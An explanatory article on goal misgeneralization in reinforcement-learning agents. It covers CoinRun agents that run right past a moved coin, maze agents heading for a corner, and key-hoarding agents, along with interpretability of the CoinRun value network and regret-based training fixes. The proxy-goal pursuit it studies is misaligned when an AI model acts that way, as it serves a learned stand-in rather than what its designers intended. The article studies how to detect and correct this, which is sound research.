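# Do explanations of agent behavior generalize across environments, or describe only one task?

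## What does it mean for an explanation of an agent to generalize?

A program has learned to run through the levels of a simple platform game and collect a coin, which always lies at the right-hand end. An observer can explain its behavior by saying that it seeks coins or that it goes right. Both explanations fit everything the program does in those levels, because every route to the coin also leads to the right-hand end.

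Moving the coin reveals the difference. An explanation generalizes if its predictions still hold after a change like that, and its reach is the set of inputs, tasks and networks for which they hold. Researchers usually work out an explanation on one network in one setting, so the reach of most findings about trained networks is unknown. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most successful accounts of the inner workings of language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

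### Agents and training runs

A program of this kind is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action in it. Game-playing agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the environment gives a number, the reward, after each action, and training makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal description, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function p that gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action a in state s, and in the agents discussed here the policy is a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the total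 reward still to come. The value function V^π(s) estimates the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows π.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained the coin-collecting agent described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an actor-critic method. The critic learns the value function, and the actor, or policy, learns to pick actions that lead to situations to which the critic assigns high value. An explanation of the actor need not hold for the critic, and in this agent the actor and critic turned out to differ.

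In each training run, a network is trained from a random starting point set by a number called the training seed. Repeating the run with a new seed produces a different network, even with the same game and code. So an explanation of one network strictly describes only that network until someone checks it on another.

### The Procgen games

Many of the experiments on this question use Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built at OpenAI. Each game comes with a generator that produces a practically endless supply of levels. A random seed determines the level, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes, and through it the layout, the visual appearance and the starting positions of objects. (This level seed has nothing to do with the training seed.)

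Other features are the same in all 16 games: the agent has 15 possible actions, it sees a 64×64-pixel color image, and the rules of movement are deterministic. Within each game, the source of reward is always the same sort of object. In CoinRun, the platform game, the generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but the player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. In Maze, a mouse has to find cheese in mazes ranging from 3×3 to 25×25 cells. In Heist, the player collects colored keys scattered through a maze to open the locks that guard a gem.

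How far we can generalize an explanation depends more on what stayed fixed during testing than on what varied. A researcher who tests the explanation "seeks coins" on a thousand new CoinRun levels varies the layout but always has the coin in the same position, so the results can't show whether the agent would seek a coin placed elsewhere.

Cobbe and colleagues built the suite to measure whether agents play well on levels they have not seen. Their usual protocol is to train on 500 levels and test on the full range the generator can produce. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. The games are also convenient for explanation because by default they demand little or no memory. A network can play them from the current image alone, so explaining its policy means explaining how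 it turns one image into a set of action probabilities.

### Goals, features and circuits

Here, an explanation is a statement about an agent's goal, features or circuits that predicts what the agent will do, including when someone intervenes on it. Requiring predictions is common. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) accept an account of a network's inner workings as a valid explanation only if it makes falsifiable predictions. Some explanations, however, aren't meant to generalize. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a whole policy, one sequence of play or one action. "It jumped because of the saw" may be a good explanation of one jump without predicting the next.

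The simplest way to explain a whole policy is to watch the agent and name its goal, which doesn't require examining the network's internals. Langosco and colleagues use the term behavioral objective for the reward that an agent appears to optimize, as opposed to the one its designers intended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioral interpretability as the study of a model through pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. If the test set never varies some property of the environment, behavior on that set cannot show whether the goal involves that property. Langosco and colleagues concede that their agent, whose goal could be described as going right, might instead have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level.

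A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers look for features in the network's activations, which are the values its internal units take for a given input, and often find them as directions in the space of those values. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on behavior connected with that concept. A set of units in the CoinRun network that respond to coins would qualify only if altering them also changed how the agent treats coins.

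A circuit is a part of a network whose components together carry out an identifiable computation. Formally, it is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit explanation of a coin-seeking agent might trace how a coin detector feeds units that compare the coin's position with the player's, and how those units raise the probability of stepping left.

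Four tools recur in this work.

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, for example whether a coin is on the screen. Its success shows that the information is present. The network may still make no use of it.
- Attribution divides an output, such as the value estimate, among the inputs or internal activations that contributed to it. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different answers for the same prediction.
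- Steering changes behavior by editing activations, most often by adding a vector. If h stands for the activations, the network continues its computation from h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength.
- Resampling replaces some activations with those the network produced on another input, say another maze. If behavior stays the same, it did not depend on whatever those activations encoded differently for the two inputs. Much of the literature knows a close relative of this as activation patching.

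Steering and resampling test causes, which probes and most attribution methods do not do alone. This difference matters for generalization. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, distinguishes explanations that only give the same outputs as the model from explanations that match its internal steps. An explanation that matches only the outputs may agree with the network on every input tried so far, but there is no particular reason to expect it to agree on the next kind of input.

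### What can change

"Generalizes" means little until one says across what. At least five changes are worth keeping apart.

1. New levels of the same kind. The generator draws fresh levels from the training distribution, the range of levels on which the agent trained.
2. A changed environment. The game is the same, but an alteration takes it outside the training distribution: the coin turns up in the middle of the level, or the cheese in an unusual part of the maze.
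3. Another task, such as Heist in place of CoinRun, with other objects and another source of reward.
4. Another training run, with the same game and code and a new training seed.
5. Another algorithm or architecture, meaning a different learning rule or a different design of network.

New levels and a changed environment alter the network's inputs but not the network itself. A new task in Procgen normally means a new network too, because the standard protocol trains a separate agent for each game. If an explanation of a CoinRun agent fails for a Heist agent, the cause may be the different task or just the different network. Language-model agents are easier to study in this one respect, since a single network can attempt many tasks.

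Some explanations can't be tested under every kind of change. "Goes right" doesn't refer to any part of the network, so researchers can check it against any agent in any game that has a left and a right. But "the twelfth unit in the third layer detects coins" refers to a unit whose number is an accident of the training run, and the twelfth unit in a second network need not do the same job. To test whether the finding carries over, researchers first have to say what would count as the same finding.

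In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways that components in two language models can correspond. They can share a function, a position in the network, a stage of training at which they appear, a set of relations to other components, or a region of weight space. A claim about a component may hold across models in one of these respects but not in another. Trott tracked a simple component, one that attends to the preceding word or word fragment, across nine training seeds at each of four model sizes. It appeared at very similar points in training, but its position varied considerably more. So universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits, can be only partly true even for a single component.

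Trott also asks what population a claim is about. Someone who examines one network and concludes that "agents learn" a certain circuit has a sample of one from an undefined population. Barez and colleagues note that even within a single model, an explanation that holds at one checkpoint, a saved stage of training, may not apply to others.

### Competence, findings and methods

People use the word "generalize" for three different things in this area, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for another.

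An agent's competence generalizes if the agent still earns high reward in unfamiliar situations. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became good at the first several. When tested on levels chosen at random, the agents scored poorly, which showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Researchers can discover this kind of failure by testing agents on a second set of levels, without an explanation of the agent.

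Whether a finding about the agent generalizes is a question about predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the relevant distinction in terms of probability. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data that researchers had when they fitted it. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data they did not have at the time. "Seeks coins" and "goes right" have equal accuracy on ordinary CoinRun levels and very unequal fruitfulness once the coin moves. (Turning reach into a number that one could compare across studies is a harder problem.)

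A third question is whether a method can be reused, which is separate from whether its findings generalize. Researchers commonly compute a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on examples without a behavior from the average on examples with it. They can do this on nearly any network, but Barez and colleagues report that a direction found for one distribution, model or task may not work reliably on others. Similarly, researchers can successfully train a new probe on every checkpoint, even though a probe from one checkpoint gets worse when applied to the next. A paper that applies its technique to five games and gets a result in each has shown that the technique can be reused, but each of the five findings may hold in only one game.

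A method can also fail in a setting where the finding may well be true. Activation patching compares two runs of a network that differ in one controlled respect. Aghzal and colleagues argue that language-model agents rarely provide such a pair of runs, because every action lengthens the text the model reads and changes the state of the environment, so no two steps share a baseline. A circuit found in a simpler setting might still operate in such an agent, but patching would be a poor way to check.

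### When the agent fails and the explanation holds

The coin agent shows that an explanation can generalize even when the agent's performance does not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Judged by reward, it generalized badly, but it could still get past obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in a changed environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The explanation "goes right" correctly predicts where the agent will run and that it will miss coins off its path, whereas "seeks coins" wrongly predicts that it will go to the coin.

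Fitting the coin experiment is only weak evidence for an explanation proposed after seeing the results. But "goes right" also passed a test it could have failed. When the agent could walk through the end wall, it kept going right, whereas "goes to the wall" predicts that it would stop there. Langosco and colleagues also report that the misgeneralization was consistent across several training seeds. "Goes right" therefore generalizes fairly well across changed environments and training runs, but not at all across tasks, since it depends on where this game placed its coins.

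Covering more environments adds little to an explanation unless it is also precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list precision, the degree to which an explanation rules things out, as a virtue of its own. Widening the account to "goes where the reward used to be" would also cover agents in other games, but the wall test counts against that version, because the agent ran past the spot next to the wall where the coin used to lie. The even broader "pursues something that went along with reward in training" is consistent with every experiment so far, but it doesn't predict where the agent will go next.

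An explanation can also fail where the network does well. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports experiments on Transformers, the type of network behind language models, with tasks such as balancing parentheses and completing code. The researchers simplified each model's internal representations with standard methods, such as clustering, and checked how well the simplified version matched the original. The match was consistently better on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalization. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes only the simplified version did. In both cases, anyone using the simplified version to explain the model would have predicted the wrong behavior.

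*Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, recommends testing an explanation under a controlled shift that preserves the supposed mechanism and breaks the competing shortcuts. Moving the coin is such a shift, but someone has to think of it first. Much work on features and circuits is motivated by the hope that looking inside the network would give the answer earlier.

There is some evidence that explanations can predict behavior on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers on artificial tasks where several rules would give perfect training accuracy. They could predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data from its attention patterns on familiar data alone. When they disabled these patterns, they found that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted, so an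 accurate prediction did not require a correct causal explanation. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the most robust predictors of whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs were features with a distinctive causal role. The two results are compatible, since a pattern that doesn't causally support a behavior can still predict it well in one family of tasks, while causal features remain more reliable predictors across many. But neither study involved an agent whose actions determine what it sees next.

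## Why does success in training not reveal which goal an agent has learned?

Reward depends only on what an agent does. If two goals call for the same actions in every training level, an agent with either goal earns the same reward, so an observer can't tell from a high score which of the two the network has learned.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. The coin is at the right-hand end except in 2% of levels, where the generator picks a side at random. Half of those levels still have the coin on the right, so "seek the coin" and "go right" require different actions in only 1% of levels. Someone who watches the agent play 100 new levels therefore has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of seeing no level that distinguishes the two goals. For 1,000 levels, the probability is about 0.00004.

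If the coin is on the left in 1% of levels, a thousand training levels will almost certainly include a few of these (ten, on average), but the agent may still not learn to seek the coin. An agent that always goes right collects the coin in the other 99% of levels, which is enough if training stops within a percentage point of a perfect score.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues built four situations of this kind from Procgen games. Each has a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. They typically trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them in a changed environment with no further training. One of the four was CoinRun with the moved coin, where the proxy was to go right.

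In their first maze experiment, the proxy was the top-right corner. Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese anywhere, but in training the researchers always put it in that corner. When they put the cheese anywhere at test time, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since by then the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. One possible reason is that when the cheese is always near the corner, going there first adds only a few steps.

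The second maze experiment removed location as a clue by placing the agent's target, a yellow diagonal line, at random positions during training. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the color and the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line). The training reward fit "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well, so whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted.

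In Keys and Chests, adapted from Heist, the proxy was instead a means to the intended goal. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only display its inventory.

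### How much variety removes the proxy?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on different mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted runs where the agent died or got stuck separately from runs where it reached the end of the level without the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents finished without it, and larger shares reduced this further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, far more than the corridor arithmetic requires for some distinguishing cases to appear.

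The same experiment shows that "ignores the coin" is only approximately true. An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers calculated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than that, so seeing the coin evidently made some difference to its behavior.

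Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) got a cleaner result when they replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten training seeds. Their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level, and its average reward was nearly identical when they made the coin invisible. "Ignores the coin" seems close to literally true of that agent. The two papers used different algorithms and architectures, and this one measured average reward while the other measured the rate of missed coins. Neither shows which difference matters.

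Shah and colleagues then varied the coin positions more widely in training. Spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that collected coins anywhere in the level. This is surprisingly little variety, since going right is still a good rule for the first four fifths of every such level. But in the maze, the agent still followed the proxy even when the cheese's position varied a good deal. There seems to be no general answer to how much variety is enough.

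It is also hard to know which kind of variety is missing from training. In another of their experiments, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are valuable. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The rules and objects were the same as in training, but by destroying the monsters, the agent had moved outside the training distribution. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

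Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most of these examples are artificial, so the examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is. But one of theirs came from an existing agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly.

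### A formal definition

Agents can also fail in a changed environment because they can no longer play. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. To separate the two kinds of failure, they compare two hypotheses about a trajectory τ, the record of one run. On the first, the policy is an "agent" in a narrow sense, one that pursues some reward function R. On the second, it is a "device", a fixed rule d that turns observations into actions without any goal. Each hypothesis is a weighted average, or mixture, over its candidates:

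p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The prior weights η_agt and η_dev represent how plausible each goal or device is before we observe the behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the changed environment.

They tried the definition out in a 20×20 gridworld. They didn't train a network for this. They wrote four kinds of behavior by hand and computed both mixtures for each:

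| Behavior | −log p_agt(τ) | −log p_dev(τ) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets one memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

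Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean that the hypothesis makes the behavior more probable. The method classifies all four rows correctly, but the second and fourth get the same score because the score measures only whether the behavior looks goal-directed. Identifying the goal takes a further step, Bayes' rule: η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). This step can only pick from a list of candidate goals. In the gridworld, the list consisted of reaching each accessible square, plus reaching the true goal wherever it was. "Go right" wasn't on the list, so the method could not have identified it as the goal.

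Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that the division into agents and devices doesn't fit systems made of several agents. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that applies outside reinforcement learning. It also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform the task. If it isn't, they count the case as a failure of capability. They attribute a goal to a system whenever it performs some task well in a given setting, so several goals can be correct at once, and the correct ones may change with the setting.

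### What behavior can identify

Inferring a reward function from behavior is the task of inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers in that field have long known that it has no unique answer. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of the problem. Representational unidentifiability is a matter of units. If R is a reward function, then αR + c, for any positive α and any constant c, leads to exactly the same optimal behavior in every environment, so nothing an observer could care about hangs on the choice. (They also put the constant reward function under this heading, because it makes every policy optimal and so no observation can rule it out.)

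Experimental unidentifiability, the serious kind, occurs when two reward functions both make the observed behavior optimal in the environment where it was observed but would lead to different behavior in another. Each experiment pairs an environment E with the policy π observed in it, and K(E, π) is the set of reward functions that fit. After a series of experiments, only the reward functions in all of these sets remain. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition rules for a fixed set of states and actions can eliminate experimental unidentifiability completely with a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

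Moving the coin ruled out the explanation that the agent seeks coins, but the agent could still have been going right or going to the wall. A second experiment, with a wall the agent could pass through, distinguished between these two explanations.

The theorem assumes, however, that the agent behaves optimally, and trained networks often don't. Without that assumption, an odd action may reflect an odd goal or a mistake in pursuing an ordinary one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a no-free-lunch result that nobody can uniquely split a policy into a reward function and a planning procedure, and that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the true split. An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent's competence, because observation alone can't establish it. In CoinRun, competence is easy to assume because the agent clears obstacles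 that would defeat an incompetent one. It is harder to judge in Keys and Chests, where an agent that chases its own inventory display could be pursuing keys or pursuing chests badly.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent has a definite reward function that the observer is uncertain about. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training data fit more than one goal, and which one the agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the network and the learning algorithm, their tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when it rests on simpler features or brings more frequent feedback than the intended goal, as keys do compared with chests. Shah and colleagues point out that the concept of goal misgeneralization doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn.

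### Which proxy, and when

The preference for yellow was less simple than it looked, because the agent often had no visible red line to choose. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the image to the agent's 64×64 pixels had made the line invisible in about half of the original mazes and the gem invisible in about a fifth. They built a simplified 5×5 maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it and its variants.

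Of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their training seed, most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the alternative was a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. A proposed explanation is that a yellow pixel is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but has trouble seeing a green line. On a plain black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. "Prefers color to shape" therefore fairly summarizes most agents in the original test, but it predicts poorly when the alternative is green, because changing only the training seed can then reverse an agent's preference.

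In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference, with shape tending to guide agents' choices more than color. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in 8×8 mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Resolution may explain part of the conflict, since an object in the largest of the original mazes took up at most four pixels, too few to show its shape clearly. But resolution can't explain all of the conflict, because most agents also preferred the yellow gem in the simplified maze, where the shapes were visible.

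More usefully, they found that the preferences were orderly. They gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Nothing in training required this, because no training maze held more than one goal object. A goal from the first stage of training also kept some of its value after the second stage, and a feature that both goals shared grew stronger and made new features harder to learn.

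Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulates how training on a given goal would change them. All 298 agents share the model's 57 fitted parameters, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two. This partly provides the prediction that Shah and colleagues found missing. But the result covers only one architecture, one algorithm and one kind of maze. It also uses a single seed for each training history, and the experiment with colored lines showed how much results can vary with the seed.

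The goal can also change during a single training run. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an open grid where the cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. A typical agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when possible. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage. The explanation "goes to the corner" would therefore have been good at one checkpoint but false by the end of training.

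Their theory of these stages describes an idealized Bayesian learner that weighs performance against simplicity. After n trajectories it favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of

F = nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, and λ measures its complexity. A simple policy with higher regret wins at first. The learner switches to a better but more complex one at about the n for which n / log n = δλ/δG, where δλ is the difference in complexity and δG the difference in regret.

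In the corridor, with a reward of 1 for the coin, "go right" has a regret of 0.01. If "seek the coin" were more complex by one unit of λ, the idealized learner would switch to it after about 650 levels, or about 9,100 if distinguishing levels were ten times rarer. The theory therefore offers a reason why a proxy can persist long after the first counterexample. Nobody has yet worked out exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training, but Elliott and colleagues measured drops in regret and rises in estimated complexity that follow the predicted pattern.

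### Training against the proxy

If rare levels carry all the information about the goal, training could concentrate on them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal there. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training, rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop anywhere within ε of the best average score. Their first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy scores well enough for training to stop but pursues the proxy after deployment and does badly on the true goal. Training can produce such a policy, but the theorem does not show that it will. The corridor agent that always goes right is an example, with α = 0.01.

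The alternative is to minimize the maximum regret. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy trains on those. If the policy had learned to "go right", the adversary would put the coin on the left every time. This method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy beforehand. The paper's second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best achievable return on any mixture of the available levels.

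In experiments with three small grid games, ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in two games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Regret-based methods usually prevented it at much smaller shares. The strongest version, which used the best achievable return for every level, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Versions that had to estimate that return were less reliable, and one did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the weaker adversaries seldom found any to replay.

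All of this requires that someone can generate levels that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. An experiment by Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that fixing the reward alone isn't enough. They repeated the maze experiment with the cheese placed in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. For the last third of training, they replaced the game's reward with one learned from a language model's judgments of the agent's behavior. Agents generalized better for seven of the ten region sizes. When the cheese was always exactly in the corner, the new reward made no difference, presumably because rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner still favored the same paths.

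Abdel Sadek and colleagues took trained agents and moved the cheese to each possible position in a fixed maze. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in a larger share of positions, but many succeeded in some parts of the maze and failed in others. Neither "goes to the corner" nor "goes to the cheese" is right for such an agent, and an explanation that predicts its behavior has to specify where in the maze each one applies.

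## Did the explanation of the CoinRun agent hold when the coin was moved?

In the experiments with moved coins and cheese, researchers changed a level and watched what the agent did. For CoinRun, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had already looked inside a network in 2020 and explained in detail how it estimates the agent's chance of finishing a level. They found a feature that detects coins, and a coin on the screen raised the estimate. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the agent was after coins. The next year, another group tested the same network in levels where the coin was somewhere else.

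### Features that raise and lower the value estimate

Hilton and colleagues trained a network with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. After about 2 billion time steps of training, the agent failed about 1 level in 200. Since the only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, the critic's value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, discounted slightly for each step it still needs.

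They wanted to know which objects in the image raise or lower this estimate. They worked mainly with the third convolutional layer, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. Let A(x) be that layer's activations for an image x, and let F be the part of the network that turns those activations into a value, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). A simple attribution method multiplies each activation by its gradient, the rate at which F changes with that activation. This can go wrong if F levels off. Suppose the value rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method attributes none of that rise to the activation.

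Integrated gradients, the method they chose, averages the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual activations:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying corresponding entries. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the activation of 2 gives the full rise of 1. The entries always add up to V(x) − F(0), so the method divides the whole estimate, apart from the fixed baseline F(0), among the layer's activations. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as good news and negative attribution as bad news.

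The layer has 32 channels, each with an activation at every position in the image, which is too many numbers to read. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. Their table held the attributions from a few thousand images, with positive and negative parts entered separately. Each resulting pattern is a direction in activation space, and most were close to a single channel. To name a direction, they looked at the image patches where it was most active. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, another to enemies moving left, and a fourth to either the agent or an enemy moving right.

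These features also helped explain mistakes. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Hilton and colleagues traced the jump to the network treating a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin.

### What editing the weights confirmed

Attribution alone doesn't test causes, so Hilton and colleagues also edited the network. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖². This removes the component of the activations along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the network uses the feature to detect buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

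They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the cause of every failure:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

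Each edit mainly increased the type of failure it targeted, although the third row also has more failures from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. But the last row shows that the edits were incomplete. An agent that can't see buzzsaws at all fails 32.20% of levels because of them, so removing the feature produced only about 39% of the possible increase. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

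The edits therefore support a causal explanation of how the agent avoids two hazards, and the explanation holds across new levels of the same kind. The edits didn't test the coin feature. Removing that feature would have been a weak test in ordinary levels, because an agent that runs to the end will collect the coin whether or not it detects the coin.

### The same network, with the coin elsewhere

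Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CoinRun agents they had trained themselves run past a moved coin. They then downloaded the network Hilton had explained to check whether it did the same in their changed levels. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, unless it happened to run into the coin.

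Such accidents are common enough to make the raw score misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting this behavior, a newly trained standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Ordinary training gives an agent no practice with this situation, because the agent is always in the center of the screen and the coin is always to its right. As Hilton and colleagues had noted, coins therefore never appear in the left half of the image.

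The group applied Hilton's tools to the changed levels. The coin, which had received positive attribution in ordinary levels, now generally received none. When they recomputed the features from the changed levels, several had many coins among their strongest examples, but some of these mixed coins with buzzsaws and others with colored ground. No single feature seemed to detect coins regardless of what surrounded them. The group considered this somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way. A plot of the value estimate over one run was clearer. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than at any point where it might have been reacting to the coin.

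The part of the explanation about coins held up poorly when the coin was moved. The part about hazards may well have held, because the agent still got past obstacles, but nobody tested this by repeating the weight edits in the changed levels.

### Hilton's objections

Hilton replied to the group, agreeing that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level but objecting to the analysis of the features.

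The test changed more than the coin's position. Hilton's network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, in which two gray squares in the top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity. The group built its changed levels from the Procgen version, which has no such squares. This could particularly affect the coin feature, which in ordinary levels also responded strongly to the horizontal-velocity square when the agent was running right at full speed. Removing the squares therefore alters the feature's activity even if the coin stays put. Hilton had published networks for both versions, so it would be fairly easy to separate the effects of the two changes.

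Hilton also pointed out that the group had used the changed levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution. The factorization keeps the directions with the most attribution, so if the coin direction's influence was reduced but not eliminated, it could drop out of the list and seem to have none. Choosing the features in ordinary levels and then measuring the attribution of those same features in the changed levels would avoid this problem.

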